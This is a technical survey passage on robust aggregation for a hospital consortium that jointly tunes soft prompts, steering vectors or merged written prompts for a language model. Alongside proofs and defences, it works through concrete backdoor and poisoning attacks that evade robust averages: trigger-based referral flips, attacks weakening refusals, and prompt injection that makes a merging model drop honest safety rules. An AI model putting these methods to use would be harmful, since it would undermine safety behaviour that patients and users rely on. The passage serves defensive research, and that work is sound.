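These limits are too loose to rank the rules. Bareilles and colleagues show that MultiKrum's true κ is between 2.7 and 7.1 in this case, and Krum's is between 1.5 and 9.7. For the trimmed mean, the limit of 6.7 allows an error of 0.37 in the example, while the simple argument about the honest range limits the error to 0.2.

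The last row looks odd given how well the method performed. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes κ to at most 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which is lower than the original κ only if n is more than 9f. With one malicious participant, a consortium would need at least ten members for this bound to show an improvement. However, mixing helped in the experiment with 17 workers and f = 4, which is far outside that range. For seven hospitals, the case for mixing therefore rests on experiments rather than on the theorem.

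Long vectors create a further problem because many small deviations, each inside the honest range for its coordinate, can add up to a large one. κ does not depend on the number of coordinates, but the spread it multiplies is a sum over all of them. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* shows that if the only assumption is a limit on the spread in any single direction, the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean grows with the square root of the number of coordinates. For a soft prompt of 20 vectors with 1,000 numbers each, that factor is about 141.

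### What the guarantee implies for tuning

A robust rule makes one round safer, but soft prompts take many rounds. In the version that Allouah and colleagues analyse, each honest participant returns the gradient of its own average error instead of a tuned vector, and the coordinator combines the gradients with a robust rule and takes a step. After T rounds, the best vector satisfies

(slope of the honest participants' average error)² ≤ 4κG² + 4LD/T.

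Here G² limits the spread of the honest gradients, L limits how sharply the slope can change, and D is how far the average error could fall from its starting value. The second term shrinks towards zero with more rounds, but the first does not. With the trimmed mean and seven hospitals, the first term is about 6G² for f = 1 and 27G² for f = 2. If the slope was already smaller than that at the start, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

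A small slope also does not guarantee a good prompt. It means that small changes to the prompt would barely improve the honest hospitals' average results, which may be true even of a mediocre prompt. The result for training on random batches is weaker, since it holds only on average over the random choices.

The theorem does not quite fit the round in which hospitals tune the prompt locally and send back the tuned version. Combining the tuned prompts gives the same result as combining the gradients if every hospital takes exactly one step of the same size, but not after several local steps. Pillutla and colleagues combine locally tuned parameters, but they prove convergence only for a least-squares problem in which every participant's data follow the same distribution. Yin and colleagues prove a result for a single round of combining fully trained parameters, but only for quadratic errors.

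The hospitals could send gradients instead. *Profit* (2023) reports experiments that tuned soft prompts both ways, so this is feasible. Sending gradients takes more communication for the same amount of tuning, but soft prompts are small enough to keep it practical.

When all honest participants have data from the same distribution, Yin and colleagues show that the remaining error shrinks as each participant gathers more data. With k examples per participant and a Byzantine share of α, the trimmed mean's error is of the order

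α/√k + 1/√(kn).

The median adds a term of order 1/k but works with more irregular data. In one of their tests, also on handwritten digits, two of 40 machines trained on reversed labels. Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain average, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

This result does not transfer well to a small consortium. The theorem for the median in effect requires more than four times as many participants as coordinates, or tens of thousands of hospitals for an ordinary soft prompt. The trimmed mean avoids that condition, but its error grows with the number of coordinates. The result also transfers poorly because the hospitals' patients differ, which is partly why the hospitals formed the consortium.

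### The cost of honest disagreement

A single limit G² on the spread of honest gradients is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case where no such limit exists. Suppose one hospital's loss is lowest at θ = 0 and has slope θ, while the other hospital's data are irrelevant to θ, so its slope is 0. The average slope is θ/2 and each hospital's slope differs from it by θ/2, so the spread is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from 0.

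They therefore allow the spread of honest gradients to be as large as

G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)².

G describes the disagreement that remains at the best compromise, where the average gradient is zero. B describes how quickly disagreement grows as the shared vector moves away from that compromise. In the two-hospital example, G = 0 and B = 1.

Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a bounded error unless

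f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

This limit is called the breakdown point. With B = 0 it is the familiar one half, with B = 1 it is a third, and with B² = 2 it is a quarter. Seven hospitals can therefore hope to withstand three malicious members only if B² is below 1/3, two if B² is below 1.5, and one if B² is below 5. Even below the breakdown point, the worst-case gap between the honest participants' average error and the lowest they could have achieved is at least

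(1/8μ) × G² × f / (n − (2 + B²)f),

where μ measures how steeply the average error rises around its minimum. For seven hospitals with f = 2, the last fraction is 2/3 when B = 0 and 2 when B = 1, so the unavoidable error triples.

The proof uses two cases in which the coordinator receives identical submissions. Suppose two hospitals strongly prefer a setting of 0, two strongly prefer some distant value z, and three weakly prefer 0. The best compromise for the honest hospitals is close to z if the first pair is malicious, and 0 if the second pair is. Any single answer is therefore badly wrong in at least one case. The weaker the preferences of the other three hospitals, the farther z can be from 0. B limits how much the strength of preferences can vary, and once f/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), z can be arbitrarily far away.

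Allouah and colleagues then tested whether training breaks down in practice when fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, or malicious. They trained a simple classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding examples of only one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine workers. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with each of four aggregation methods: the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. All four consistently failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded a quarter, which happened when there were four or more Byzantine workers. A consortium's training could therefore fail even with a large honest majority.

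Robust gradient descent is proven to converge when κB² is below 1. With the trimmed mean and f = 2, the proof requires B² to be below 0.15, a limit ten times stricter than the one set by the impossibility result. Even within that range, malicious participants may slow training, because the proven convergence rate contains the factor 1 − κB².

Later work has mostly confirmed and extended these limits. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar argument to derive an unavoidable error for training on random batches. It constructs two problems that have different best answers but give the coordinator the same combined vector. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) gives a simpler construction with two honest workers and one coordinate. A rule that meets the definition of robustness can be consistently biased towards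 one of the workers, so that training precisely minimises the wrong function. More rounds or larger batches cannot remove this error.

Other papers examine the disagreement itself. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) bounds B using the similarity in how the honest participants' errors curve, and *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) tracks how disagreement changes during training. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) finds that participants who can submit anything do more damage on new cases than those who can only corrupt their data.

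Without a coordinator, the limit is again one third when all participants can communicate directly with each other. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2025) studies participants who repeatedly adjust their vectors towards their neighbours' vectors. It extends the limit to sparser networks, where it depends on how well the honest participants are connected. Repeating the exchange brings the honest vectors closer together, but each step can also add a small bias, which accumulates.

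None of these experiments used a soft prompt that governs a language model. Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the geometric median to federated tuning of language models in *FedEAT*, and they remark that robust aggregation has not been extensively validated in that setting. Their threat model is an adversary who alters the model's inputs, so their results do not show whether the geometric median stops a malicious participant.

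### When soft prompts can be averaged

The definition of robustness treats the honest average as the right answer. This makes sense only if the average of several good soft prompts is also a good soft prompt, which may not be true even when every organisation is honest.

Averaging can fail when hospitals start tuning from different prompts. Suppose a model's behaviour depends on the product of two numbers in the prompt, and the hospitals want that product to be 1. One hospital tunes its prompt to (1, 1) and another to (−1, −1). Both prompts work perfectly, but their average is (0, 0), whose product is 0. A real soft prompt has thousands of numbers, so the same problem can arise in many more ways. Hospitals are less likely to end up with incompatible prompts if they start each round from the same broadcast prompt and change it only a little. They should also agree on the prompt's length and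 position, and on the exact version of the model.

Starting every site from the same prompt is not always enough for averaging to work. *FedRAPP* (2026) tested DART, a method that tunes prompts for image classification on both the image side and the text side. Tuning at each site alone gave the best results in the whole comparison. Every method of combining the prompts did far worse, even when all sites had the same classes, probably because DART tunes the two prompts to fit each other and averaging across sites destroyed that fit. A robust average would not fix this, because it estimates the same average. Krum might do better, since it returns a prompt that one site actually tuned, although that site may be malicious.

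The hospitals can check this before considering attackers by running a trial with trusted participants, in which they average pairs of submissions and test each midpoint on a shared set of questions. If the midpoints do much worse than the two original prompts, no rule based on averaging is suitable. The hospitals should also test the combined prompt at each site separately, since *Profit* warns that a prompt tuned for the average may work poorly on an individual participant's data.

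### When steering vectors can be averaged

Steering vectors fit the theory better than soft prompts in one respect, because they need no training rounds. Each hospital can compute its vector by averaging activation differences, and the coordinator then averages the vectors once. The definition of robustness applies directly to that average, so the convergence theorems are unnecessary, but the hospitals' vectors have to be comparable.

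*Scale* matters because all of these rules compare numbers or distances. Suppose three hospitals submit (1, 1), (5, 5) and (1, −1). The first two point in the same direction but are 5.7 apart, while the first and third are only 2 apart, so Krum would treat the third as the first one's closer neighbour. The hospitals can avoid this by scaling every vector to length 1, combining them and choosing the steering strength separately. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) treats strength as a separate setting. However, if the honest vectors point in very different directions, their average will be short, and scaling it back up will also magnify whatever the malicious hospitals added.

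The same paper also uses a separate vector for each layer, added at the matching layer. Averaging vectors across layers is meaningless because coordinate 50 at layer 10 may be unrelated to coordinate 50 at layer 20. *FLoKD* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which participants send activations from different blocks of a language model. It averages each block only over the participants who contributed to it, because counting missing contributions as zeros would make the result too small.

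That remedy weakens security. If only four of the seven hospitals submit a vector for layer 12, the fault budget for that layer can be at most one. The full consortium could withstand two malicious hospitals under an honest majority, but two among these four would hold half the votes. It is better to fix the layers in advance and require every hospital to submit a vector for each one. The hospitals should also fix the model version, the position in the text at which they record activations and the type of prompt pairs.

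Robust averaging can also help inside each hospital. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested several robust averages on steering vectors built from partly corrupted examples. A method by Lee and Valiant was the most consistently effective. It finds the central part of the data, gives points outside it less weight the farther away they are, and averages again. A hospital with hundreds of examples could use this method to keep a few bad records from spoiling its vector. The hospital would then be less likely to count against the consortium's fault budget, but the method would not protect the consortium from a hospital that lies about its result.

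### From a small distance to a change in behaviour

Even if the vectors are comparable and the rule keeps its guarantee, the hospitals care about what the model does with the result. The proofs connect the two by assuming that the error is smooth, meaning that its slope cannot change faster than some limit L. Pillutla and colleagues show, for instance, that the geometric median's excess error is at most

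4L/(1 − 2θ)²

times the squared distance from the best vector to the farthest honest submission. With two malicious hospitals out of seven, that is about 22L. The vector passes through many nonlinear layers before it affects an answer, so L may be large, and hospitals that want to use the formula would need an estimate of it for their own model.

Even if L were known, it would limit only the average error on the honest hospitals' cases, and perhaps none of those cases contains an attacker's trigger.

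## Backdoors that robust averages let through

A small change to a shared vector can leave the answers to ordinary questions unchanged and reverse the answer to a rare one. Suppose the shared vector is (a, b) and each patient's question has two features, x and y. The model refers the patient to a doctor when ax + by is above 0. Ordinary questions about chest pain have x = 1 and y = 0, while a question with the attacker's trigger has x = 1 and y = 30.

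All seven hospitals submit a = 1. The five honest ones have no cases that show the right value of b, so their values differ only by chance: −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. Their average vector is (1, 0), which gives ordinary and triggered questions a score of 1, so the model refers both patients. If the two malicious hospitals submit b = −0.1, the median and the trimmed mean of the seven values are both −0.05. The ordinary question still scores 1, but the triggered question scores 1 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.5, so the model does not refer that patient.

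The trimmed mean's robustness guarantee holds throughout, since the squared error is 0.0025, half the honest spread of 0.005, and the guarantee allows 6.7 times the spread. The guarantee limits how far the vector moves, but a score can change by as much as that distance multiplied by the length of the question's feature vector, and the attacker chooses the trigger. The average error hardly changes either. If one question in 10,000 contains the trigger and the model gets all of those wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points.

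### Small changes and rare inputs

Early work on robust averages assumed that a harmful submission would lie far from the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that it can be close to them. The paper's experiments predate soft prompts and concern image classifiers, so the figures are dated, but the argument still applies.

A malicious value becomes the median if enough honest values lie beyond it. With 24 malicious workers out of 50, two honest values are enough, and Baruch and colleagues calculate that the malicious value can then sit 1.75 standard deviations from the honest mean. Two malicious hospitals out of seven also need two honest values beyond theirs. They can place their value up to about half a standard deviation above the mean, which is where the second highest of five honest values lies on average.

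A malicious vector shifted by half a standard deviation in every coordinate can still be closer to the honest average than the honest vectors are. If the coordinates vary independently, an honest vector is typically σ√d from the average, where σ is the standard deviation in each coordinate and d is the number of coordinates. The malicious vector is half as far from it, so Krum, which favours central submissions, may well choose it. The malicious deviations all serve the same aim, so they don't cancel out as the random honest ones largely do.

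Baruch and colleagues made 20% of the workers malicious and cut the accuracy of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%. With the same share, they also planted backdoors without hurting accuracy. They defeated defences including the trimmed mean, Krum, and Bulyan, which applies Krum and then a trimmed mean. Their attacker did not see the honest workers' data, but it could estimate how much their updates varied because all workers had data from the same distribution. A malicious hospital would estimate this less accurately because hospitals differ, but those differences would also let its updates deviate further without standing out.

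*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which also predates the soft-prompt studies, explained why rare inputs suit an attacker. Wang and colleagues start from adversarial examples, inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a trained model give a wrong answer. They prove that if a model has such an example, then under mild conditions a change to its weights can create a backdoor. The size of the weight change is at most a constant times the size of the input change, where the constant depends on the case.

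A single layer of a network gives the intuition. The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, so changing the input by δ changes the output by Wδ. An attacker can get the same output for the original x by adding the matrix

(Wδ)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

to W. The size of this addition is ‖Wδ‖/‖x‖, which is small when δ is small, and it has no effect on inputs at right angles to x. Soft-prompt tuning leaves W unchanged, so the theorem does not cover it directly. However, an attacker can still look for a trigger to which the unchanged model is already sensitive.

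Wang and colleagues also prove that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, though many actual backdoors may be easy to find. They add that gradient-based methods are unlikely to find a backdoor confined to extremely rare inputs.

Wang and colleagues used unusual but natural inputs, such as positive tweets about one film director, which the model learned to label as negative. The attacks worked when 0.5% to 1% of users were malicious, even with defences such as Krum, MultiKrum, added noise and limits on the length of each update. For the hospitals, the equivalent might be questions about a disease that affects one patient in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 ordinary questions would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. The researchers also found that filtering out suspected attackers removed honest users with diverse data, so a filter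 might exclude the rural hospital too.

### Four tests on soft prompts

Four studies have tested backdoors in jointly tuned soft prompts. Zhao and colleagues used language models that classify text. *BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text labels into vectors and gives each image the label whose vector is most similar to its own. The soft prompt goes in front of the label's text. *SABRE-FL* (ICLR 2026) and Zhai and colleagues also used CLIP.

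| Study | Model | Participants | Malicious | Rules and defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | BERT, RoBERTa, T5 | 10 | 1 | Plain average |
| Zhang and colleagues | CLIP, two versions | 20 in one illustration | 10% to 40% | Plain average, MultiKrum, added noise, FoolsGold, Multi Metric |
| *SABRE-FL* | CLIP | Not stated; 32 in one test | 25% | Plain average, median, trimmed mean, norm bounding, FLAME, its own detector |
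| Zhai and colleagues | CLIP | 20 | 1 | Plain average, Krum, trimmed mean, bucketing, FoolsGold, LaSA, FLTrust, FLAME, CRFL |

The attack that Zhao and colleagues tested failed only at the averaging step. In one task that they tracked round by round, the malicious participant's own prompt reached a 100% attack success rate after a single round of local tuning, which shows that a soft prompt can hold a backdoor. Averaging diluted the backdoor, and the averaged prompt's success rate stayed low. Across three models, eight datasets and two ways of dividing the data, that rate never rose more than six percentage points above its level without an attack. The malicious participant had a tenth of the weight in the average and did not scale up its submission.

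Zhang and colleagues tested a stronger attacker, which tuned its trigger and prompt to work together. In their tests of defences, the attack success rate was between 71% and nearly 100% with plain averaging, and between 82% and 97% with MultiKrum. In one case, MultiKrum raised the success rate from 71% to 83%. The share of malicious participants in these tests is not clear from the paper, but in most cases the success rate approached 100% once more than a fifth of participants were malicious.

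The other defences worked inconsistently. Multi Metric, which combines several measures of how unusual a submission is, cut the rate to 2% for one model and dataset but left it at 99.9% for another. FoolsGold nearly eliminated the backdoor for one version of CLIP on satellite images, but accuracy on clean images fell from 76% to 32%, below the 37.5% that CLIP achieved without tuning. Zhang and colleagues did not test the median or the trimmed mean.

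*SABRE-FL* tested robust averages and two other defences. Norm bounding shortens any submission that exceeds a length limit. FLAME groups the submissions to find suspicious ones, limits their length and adds noise. The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, on five image datasets.

| Defence | Flowers | Pets | Textures | Aircraft | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 41.7 | 16.3 | 34.8 | 93.9 | 20.6 |
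| Norm bounding | 22.0 | 22.5 | 37.5 | 86.2 | 17.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 12.3 | 5.6 | 31.0 | 83.1 | 6.4 |
| Median | 10.4 | 5.3 | 28.1 | 79.4 | 5.5 |
| FLAME | 3.8 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| *SABRE-FL*'s detector | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 1.9 |

The median, a robust average, cut the attack's success by about two-thirds or more on three datasets, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. However, it did little against the attack on the texture and aircraft datasets, and a consortium cannot know in advance which of these datasets its own task resembles.

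### A detector that looks at the data

The detector in *SABRE-FL* ignores the submitted prompts and examines the data behind them. Each participant sends the coordinator an embedding of each of its training images, produced by CLIP's unchanged image encoder. A trigger that can fool CLIP must shift an image's embedding, and a small neural network can learn to recognise that shift. The coordinator trains this network beforehand on a public collection of images, some with triggers and some without. It then scores participant k by the share of its embeddings that the network flags,

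Sₖ = (D(z₁) + D(z₂) + … + D(zₘ)) / m,

where m is the number of embeddings and D is 1 for a flagged embedding and 0 otherwise. The coordinator excludes the f participants with the highest scores and averages the remaining prompts.

The theoretical support is weaker than the results. *SABRE-FL* states a lemma that assumes that every triggered image's embedding lies more than some distance ε from the embedding of the same image without the trigger, and that the detector makes almost no errors on its training data. It concludes that the detector should generalise well to new participants, but it gives no proof, and the conclusion does not follow. Suppose clean embeddings are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the trigger adds 1. Every triggered embedding is then 1 away from its clean version, but a detector given only the number 57 cannot tell whether it is a clean 57 or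 a triggered 56. The lemma needs the clean and triggered embeddings to form separate groups that stay separate when the data or the trigger changes.

The experiments suggest that this often happens. A detector trained on flowers instead of the usual mixed objects reduced the attack's success rate on aircraft from 91.5% to 0.2%. Detection worked less well when participants' data differed strongly. With the most even division of the aircraft images, the usual detector cut the success rate from 86.7% to 0.1%. With the most uneven division, the rate was 81.3% without the detector and 89.6% with it. The hospitals' situation may be closer to the uneven division.

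The detector also excludes f participants even when none are malicious. With seven honest hospitals and f = 2, it would drop two in every round, quite possibly those with the most unusual patients. *SABRE-FL* reports that wrongly removing one or two honest participants barely changed average accuracy, but accuracy can fall seriously for a dropped hospital's patients even when the average barely changes.

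The most serious weakness is that participants supply their own embeddings. The detector can catch a participant that poisons its data and reports those data truthfully, but a less truthful one could send embeddings of clean images unrelated to its prompt. To rule that out, the coordinator would need evidence that the prompt came from the reported data. The method also requires each hospital to send a vector for every patient's question, which is uncomfortably close to sharing the records. *SABRE-FL* accepts this trade-off and argues that embeddings from an unchanged encoder are less likely to leak private information.

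### When the prompt looks normal

Zhai and colleagues tested an attacker that relies mainly on the trigger and much less on the prompt. Every participant uses the same unchanged copy of CLIP, so the attacker can look for a trigger to which CLIP is already sensitive and then only needs to change the shared prompt slightly. The trigger never leaves the attacker's site.

None of the nine rules and defences tested made much difference. Averaged over three datasets and three kinds of soft prompt, the attack success rate ranged from 96.6% with Krum to 98.3% with plain averaging. It was 98.0% with the trimmed mean and 97.9% with FLAME. FLAME had held the attack in *SABRE-FL* to between 3% and 16%, with the same kind of model and a much larger malicious share. The studies divided their data differently, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows that a defence that stops one backdoor can fail against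 another.

Part of this success did not depend on joint tuning. On one dataset, the trigger alone succeeded 49.75% of the time without any poisoned prompt, compared with 90.36% for the full attack and 21.32% when the full attack used a random trigger. Anyone who knows the model and can alter its inputs could therefore achieve about half the attack's success rate without joining the consortium. Poisoning the prompt added about 41 percentage points, and far more under some defences, such as Krum, where the rate rose from 25% to 85%. An aggregation rule could at best remove this added part.

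In a two-dimensional plot of the submitted prompts, the malicious one almost coincided with the honest average, while those from older attacks stood apart. Such a plot can hide differences in other dimensions, so it does not prove that the malicious prompt is undetectable, though the failure of the defences also suggests this. The set-up favoured the attacker, who had full knowledge of the model. Honest prompts also probably differed a good deal, because each participant had images from five classes that no other participant had.

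Zhai and colleagues conclude that looking for anomalies in prompt updates is not enough. Their evidence supports this for the defences they tested, which did not include *SABRE-FL*'s detector. That detector examines embeddings, which this trigger shifts strongly, so it might catch an attacker that reported its data truthfully. If the attacker misreported its data, the detector would receive only clean-looking embeddings and a normal-looking prompt. It is also unclear whether a detector trained on faint noise spread over a whole image would recognise the small patch that Zhai and colleagues used.

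### From image labels to refusals

None of the four studies tests whether a poisoned soft prompt can make a language model answer a request it should refuse. The one study that used language models only had them classify text. Refusal could be harder to attack than classification, because the model's own training supports it, or easier, because a single direction in the model's activations can control it.

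The nearest evidence comes from research on organisations that jointly train a language model's weights. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Cloud*, studied a single malicious participant and three models trained to refuse harmful requests. Two checks worked against simple attacks. The coordinator rejected updates that performed poorly on ordinary tasks, and sent harmful requests to each submitted model to see how it responded. An attack that took effect only with a trigger succeeded 80% of the time and had a detection rate of 7%.

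In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested five backdoor attacks on jointly tuned language models, with ten participants and up to 40% of them malicious. With plain averaging, Meta's LLaMA2-7B-Chat complied with 43% to 57% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. With the FLAME defence, it still complied with 37% to 55%. The plainly averaged model also complied with 40% to 47% of harmful requests without the trigger. Much of the damage was therefore a general loss of refusals, which an ordinary safety test would reveal.

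Their own defence reduced compliance on triggered requests to between 1% and 21%. It looks for participants whose updates are unusually similar, on the theory that attackers share a goal while honest participants have varied data. This signal would be missing in the case that Tang and colleagues studied, because the single malicious hospital had no accomplice.

Both studies let participants change far more numbers than a soft prompt contains. In Chen and colleagues' study, each participant tuned about 17 million numbers, while a prompt of 20 vectors with 1,000 numbers each contains 20,000. The small size of a soft prompt might limit what a malicious one can do, but the results with CLIP suggest that the hospitals should not rely on this.

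### Steering vectors that weaken safety

Steering vectors can weaken refusals directly, but the evidence on them comes from single owners, not consortia. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* links steering to a broader problem, in which pushing a model towards one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Steering vectors are therefore a plausible target for a malicious hospital, but these findings do not show how much of the hospital's influence would remain after robust averaging.

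Steering vectors do make tampering easier for the hospitals to test for. The vector is the same for every question, so a change Δ shifts each question's position along the refusal direction r by the same amount, r·Δ, at that layer. Requests that the model only just refuses are the first to get through, so the hospitals can test those. A hidden trigger may still be possible, since later layers respond differently to different inputs, but a poisoned vector seems better suited to weakening refusals in general.

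The coordinator can also measure each submission along r before combining them. Suppose the vectors have 4,096 coordinates, honest values vary independently with standard deviation σ in each, and r gives every coordinate equal weight. A malicious vector that differs from the honest average by σ/2 in every coordinate, always towards less refusal, looks ordinary in each one. Along r, it is

(σ/2) × √4096 = 32σ

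from the honest average, while honest vectors typically differ from it by only about σ. Real coordinates vary together, so the gap would be smaller, and a hospital with an honest reason for a more permissive policy would also stand out. The coordinator would have to estimate r itself from prompts it trusts. With a backdoored soft prompt, it does not know the trigger, so it has no such direction to check.

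## Merging written prompts with a language model

The hospitals could share written prompts instead of vectors, but the coordinator would then have no numbers to take a median of. In FedTextGrad, which Chen and colleagues proposed, a language model can combine the prompts instead. Language models also tune the prompt at each hospital.

### How a language model tunes a prompt

FedTextGrad builds on a method for a single owner called TextGrad. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, describe a cycle that a hospital could run on its own past questions:

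1. The model answers a question using the current prompt.
2. A second call to the model evaluates the answer, for example by comparing it with one that a clinician approved.
3. The model explains how the answer should change to earn a better evaluation.
4. The model receives the prompt, the answer and this criticism, and explains how the prompt should change.
5. The model writes a new prompt that takes the criticism into account.

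Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a child, and the model replies with the adult dose. The evaluation marks the answer as unsafe. The first criticism is that the dose depends on the child's age and weight, and the second is that the prompt never mentions children. The new prompt tells the model to ask for the patient's age before naming a dose.

When TextGrad handles several questions at once, it joins the criticisms end to end before rewriting the prompt. In one example on a reasoning task, the rewritten prompt raised accuracy from 77.8% to 91.9%. The hospitals can also add restrictions in ordinary language, such as an instruction not to change the chest-pain rule. Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that models follow simple restrictions, though less reliably when there are many.

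### Textual gradients and real ones

The third and fourth steps imitate the chain rule of calculus. If p is the prompt, a the answer and E the evaluation, the chain rule would be

∂E/∂p = ∂E/∂a × ∂a/∂p.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the criticism a textual gradient, but they say the term is a metaphor. The convergence theorem for robust averaging needs real gradients, because it relies on their lengths, the distances between them and the fact that a small enough step against the gradient reduces the error. A written criticism has no length, and the analogy does not define the size of a step.

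In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the criticism behaves like a gradient. They tuned prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. In some runs, they gave the optimiser wrong answers labelled as correct. If the criticism behaved like a gradient, this should have made the prompts less accurate, but accuracy did not fall significantly on any of the three tasks. Their main comparisons had a 79% chance of detecting a large fall, so they could easily have missed a small one.

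Melcer and colleagues think that rewriting mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely adds a lesson from a particular question. If that also holds for medical questions, rewriting will tend to miss the specific lesson that the rural hospital joined to contribute, about patients who live far from a doctor, even when every hospital is honest.

### Joining or summarising the submissions

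In a round of FedTextGrad, each participant runs a few TextGrad steps on its own data and submits the resulting prompt. Chen and colleagues let participants keep a rewritten prompt only if it did no worse than the old one on the same small batch of questions. The coordinator then either joins the submissions end to end or has a language model summarise them.

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods with three participants and a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

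| Task | Concatenation | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Concatenation did better on all three tasks, but the prompt gets longer with every participant. Chen and colleagues worried about exceeding GPT-4's limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Newer models accept far longer inputs, so contradictions are probably the more lasting problem. If two hospitals disagree about children's doses, the concatenated prompt contains both instructions, and the model has to choose between them each time a parent asks.

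Summaries are shorter but can lose details or pack them too tightly. Chen and colleagues blame uneven information density, which they measure with surprisal. The surprisal of a word w is

I(w) = −log₂ P(w | the preceding words),

where P is the probability that a language model gives the word. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. If three words have surprisals of 2, 2 and 2, the information is perfectly even. Surprisals of 1, 1 and 4 have the same average, but their variance is 2 instead of 0.

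Chen and colleagues' remedy is to ask the summarising model to spread the information evenly. When each participant had a different task, this raised average accuracy from 0.73 to 0.75, from 0.78 to 0.79 or from 0.72 to 0.74, depending on how many questions the participants used at a time. These gains are no larger than the variation they report for each figure. The mean and maximum surprisal were nearly the same with either instruction, so it is unclear whether evenness explains the gains. Another remedy, concatenating until the prompt reached 800 tokens and then summarising, generally did worse than using either method throughout.

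Merging can lower accuracy even without an attack. On three harder reasoning tasks with GPT-4o, accuracy was 0.53, 0.37 and 0.33 when one owner tuned the prompt on all the data. It fell to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.27 when participants tuned separately and the coordinator summarised their prompts. On a set of hard mathematics problems, however, it rose from 0.46 to 0.50. Splitting the same data among more participants also reduced accuracy. The hospitals should therefore measure the accuracy of a merge without an attacker before they treat a poor result as a sign of an attack.

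### Why a merged text has no robustness bound

When the honest hospitals all submit the same vector, a robust rule must return exactly that vector. The equivalent requirement for text is called unanimity validity.

Suppose six honest hospitals submit the same page of instructions, P, and the malicious one submits a different page, Q. Concatenation returns six copies of P and one of Q, so it fails the requirement. Adding honest members would not help, because even with 99 copies of P, the result would still contain all of Q. Concatenation therefore has a fault budget of zero for a consortium of any size.

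Summarising fails for a similar reason. Chen and colleagues instruct the summarising model to preserve all the original information, so a model that follows the instruction perfectly will keep the rules in Q as well as those in P. A capable model might leave out a rule that looks dangerous, but that would depend on the model's own judgement, and no theorem establishes when it will happen.

Limiting how much the text can change would not be enough either. If an attacker adds an exception for chest pain to one rule in a 40-rule prompt, the other 39 rules stay unchanged, but the model may stop referring patients with chest pain to a doctor. Text has no accepted equivalent of the smoothness limit L, which ties small changes in a vector to small changes in the error. Filters that measure distances between embeddings have the same problem.

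The attacker can also interfere with the merging itself. If t₁ to t₇ are the submitted texts and M is the merging model, the new prompt is

M(merging instructions + t₁ + t₂ + … + t₇).

A coordinator that computes a median follows the same procedure whatever numbers it receives. But the merging model receives its instructions and the submissions as one stream of text, so t₇ can affect how it treats t₁ to t₆. t₇ might cause the model to drop the honest hospitals' rule about chest pain. Security researchers call this prompt injection, an attack in which text that a model should only process changes what the model does.

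None of this proves that an attack will succeed against a particular model, but it means the hospitals have to rely on experiments, whereas a consortium that shares vectors could use a proof.

### An attack that survives merging

In *CPInj*, Liao, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on FedTextGrad. The attacker aims to cause harm, which in the main experiments means wrong answers in the correct format. The harmful instruction also has to survive both the merge and the honest participants' later rewriting, and the attack has to stay hidden from the coordinator.

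In the standard setting, one of three participants was malicious, and a trusted coordinator summarised the prompts. Tuning lasted three rounds of four local steps each. The attacker knew the original task prompt, could use the model and had a small sample of questions with answers, but did not see the other participants' data.

The table shows accuracy in per cent after tuning without an attack and after tuning with one. Three tasks are mathematical, FOLIO tests logic, and PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research.

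| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 67 → 64 | 82 → 44 | 79 → 75 |
| AoPS (mathematics from an online forum) | 45 → 21 | 47 → 41 | 44 → 26 |
| LiveBench mathematics | 33 → 18 | 71 → 55 | 67 → 42 |
| FOLIO | 77 → 51 | 77 → 59 | 71 → 65 |
| PubMedQA | 71 → 51 | 72 → 17 | 81 → 18 |

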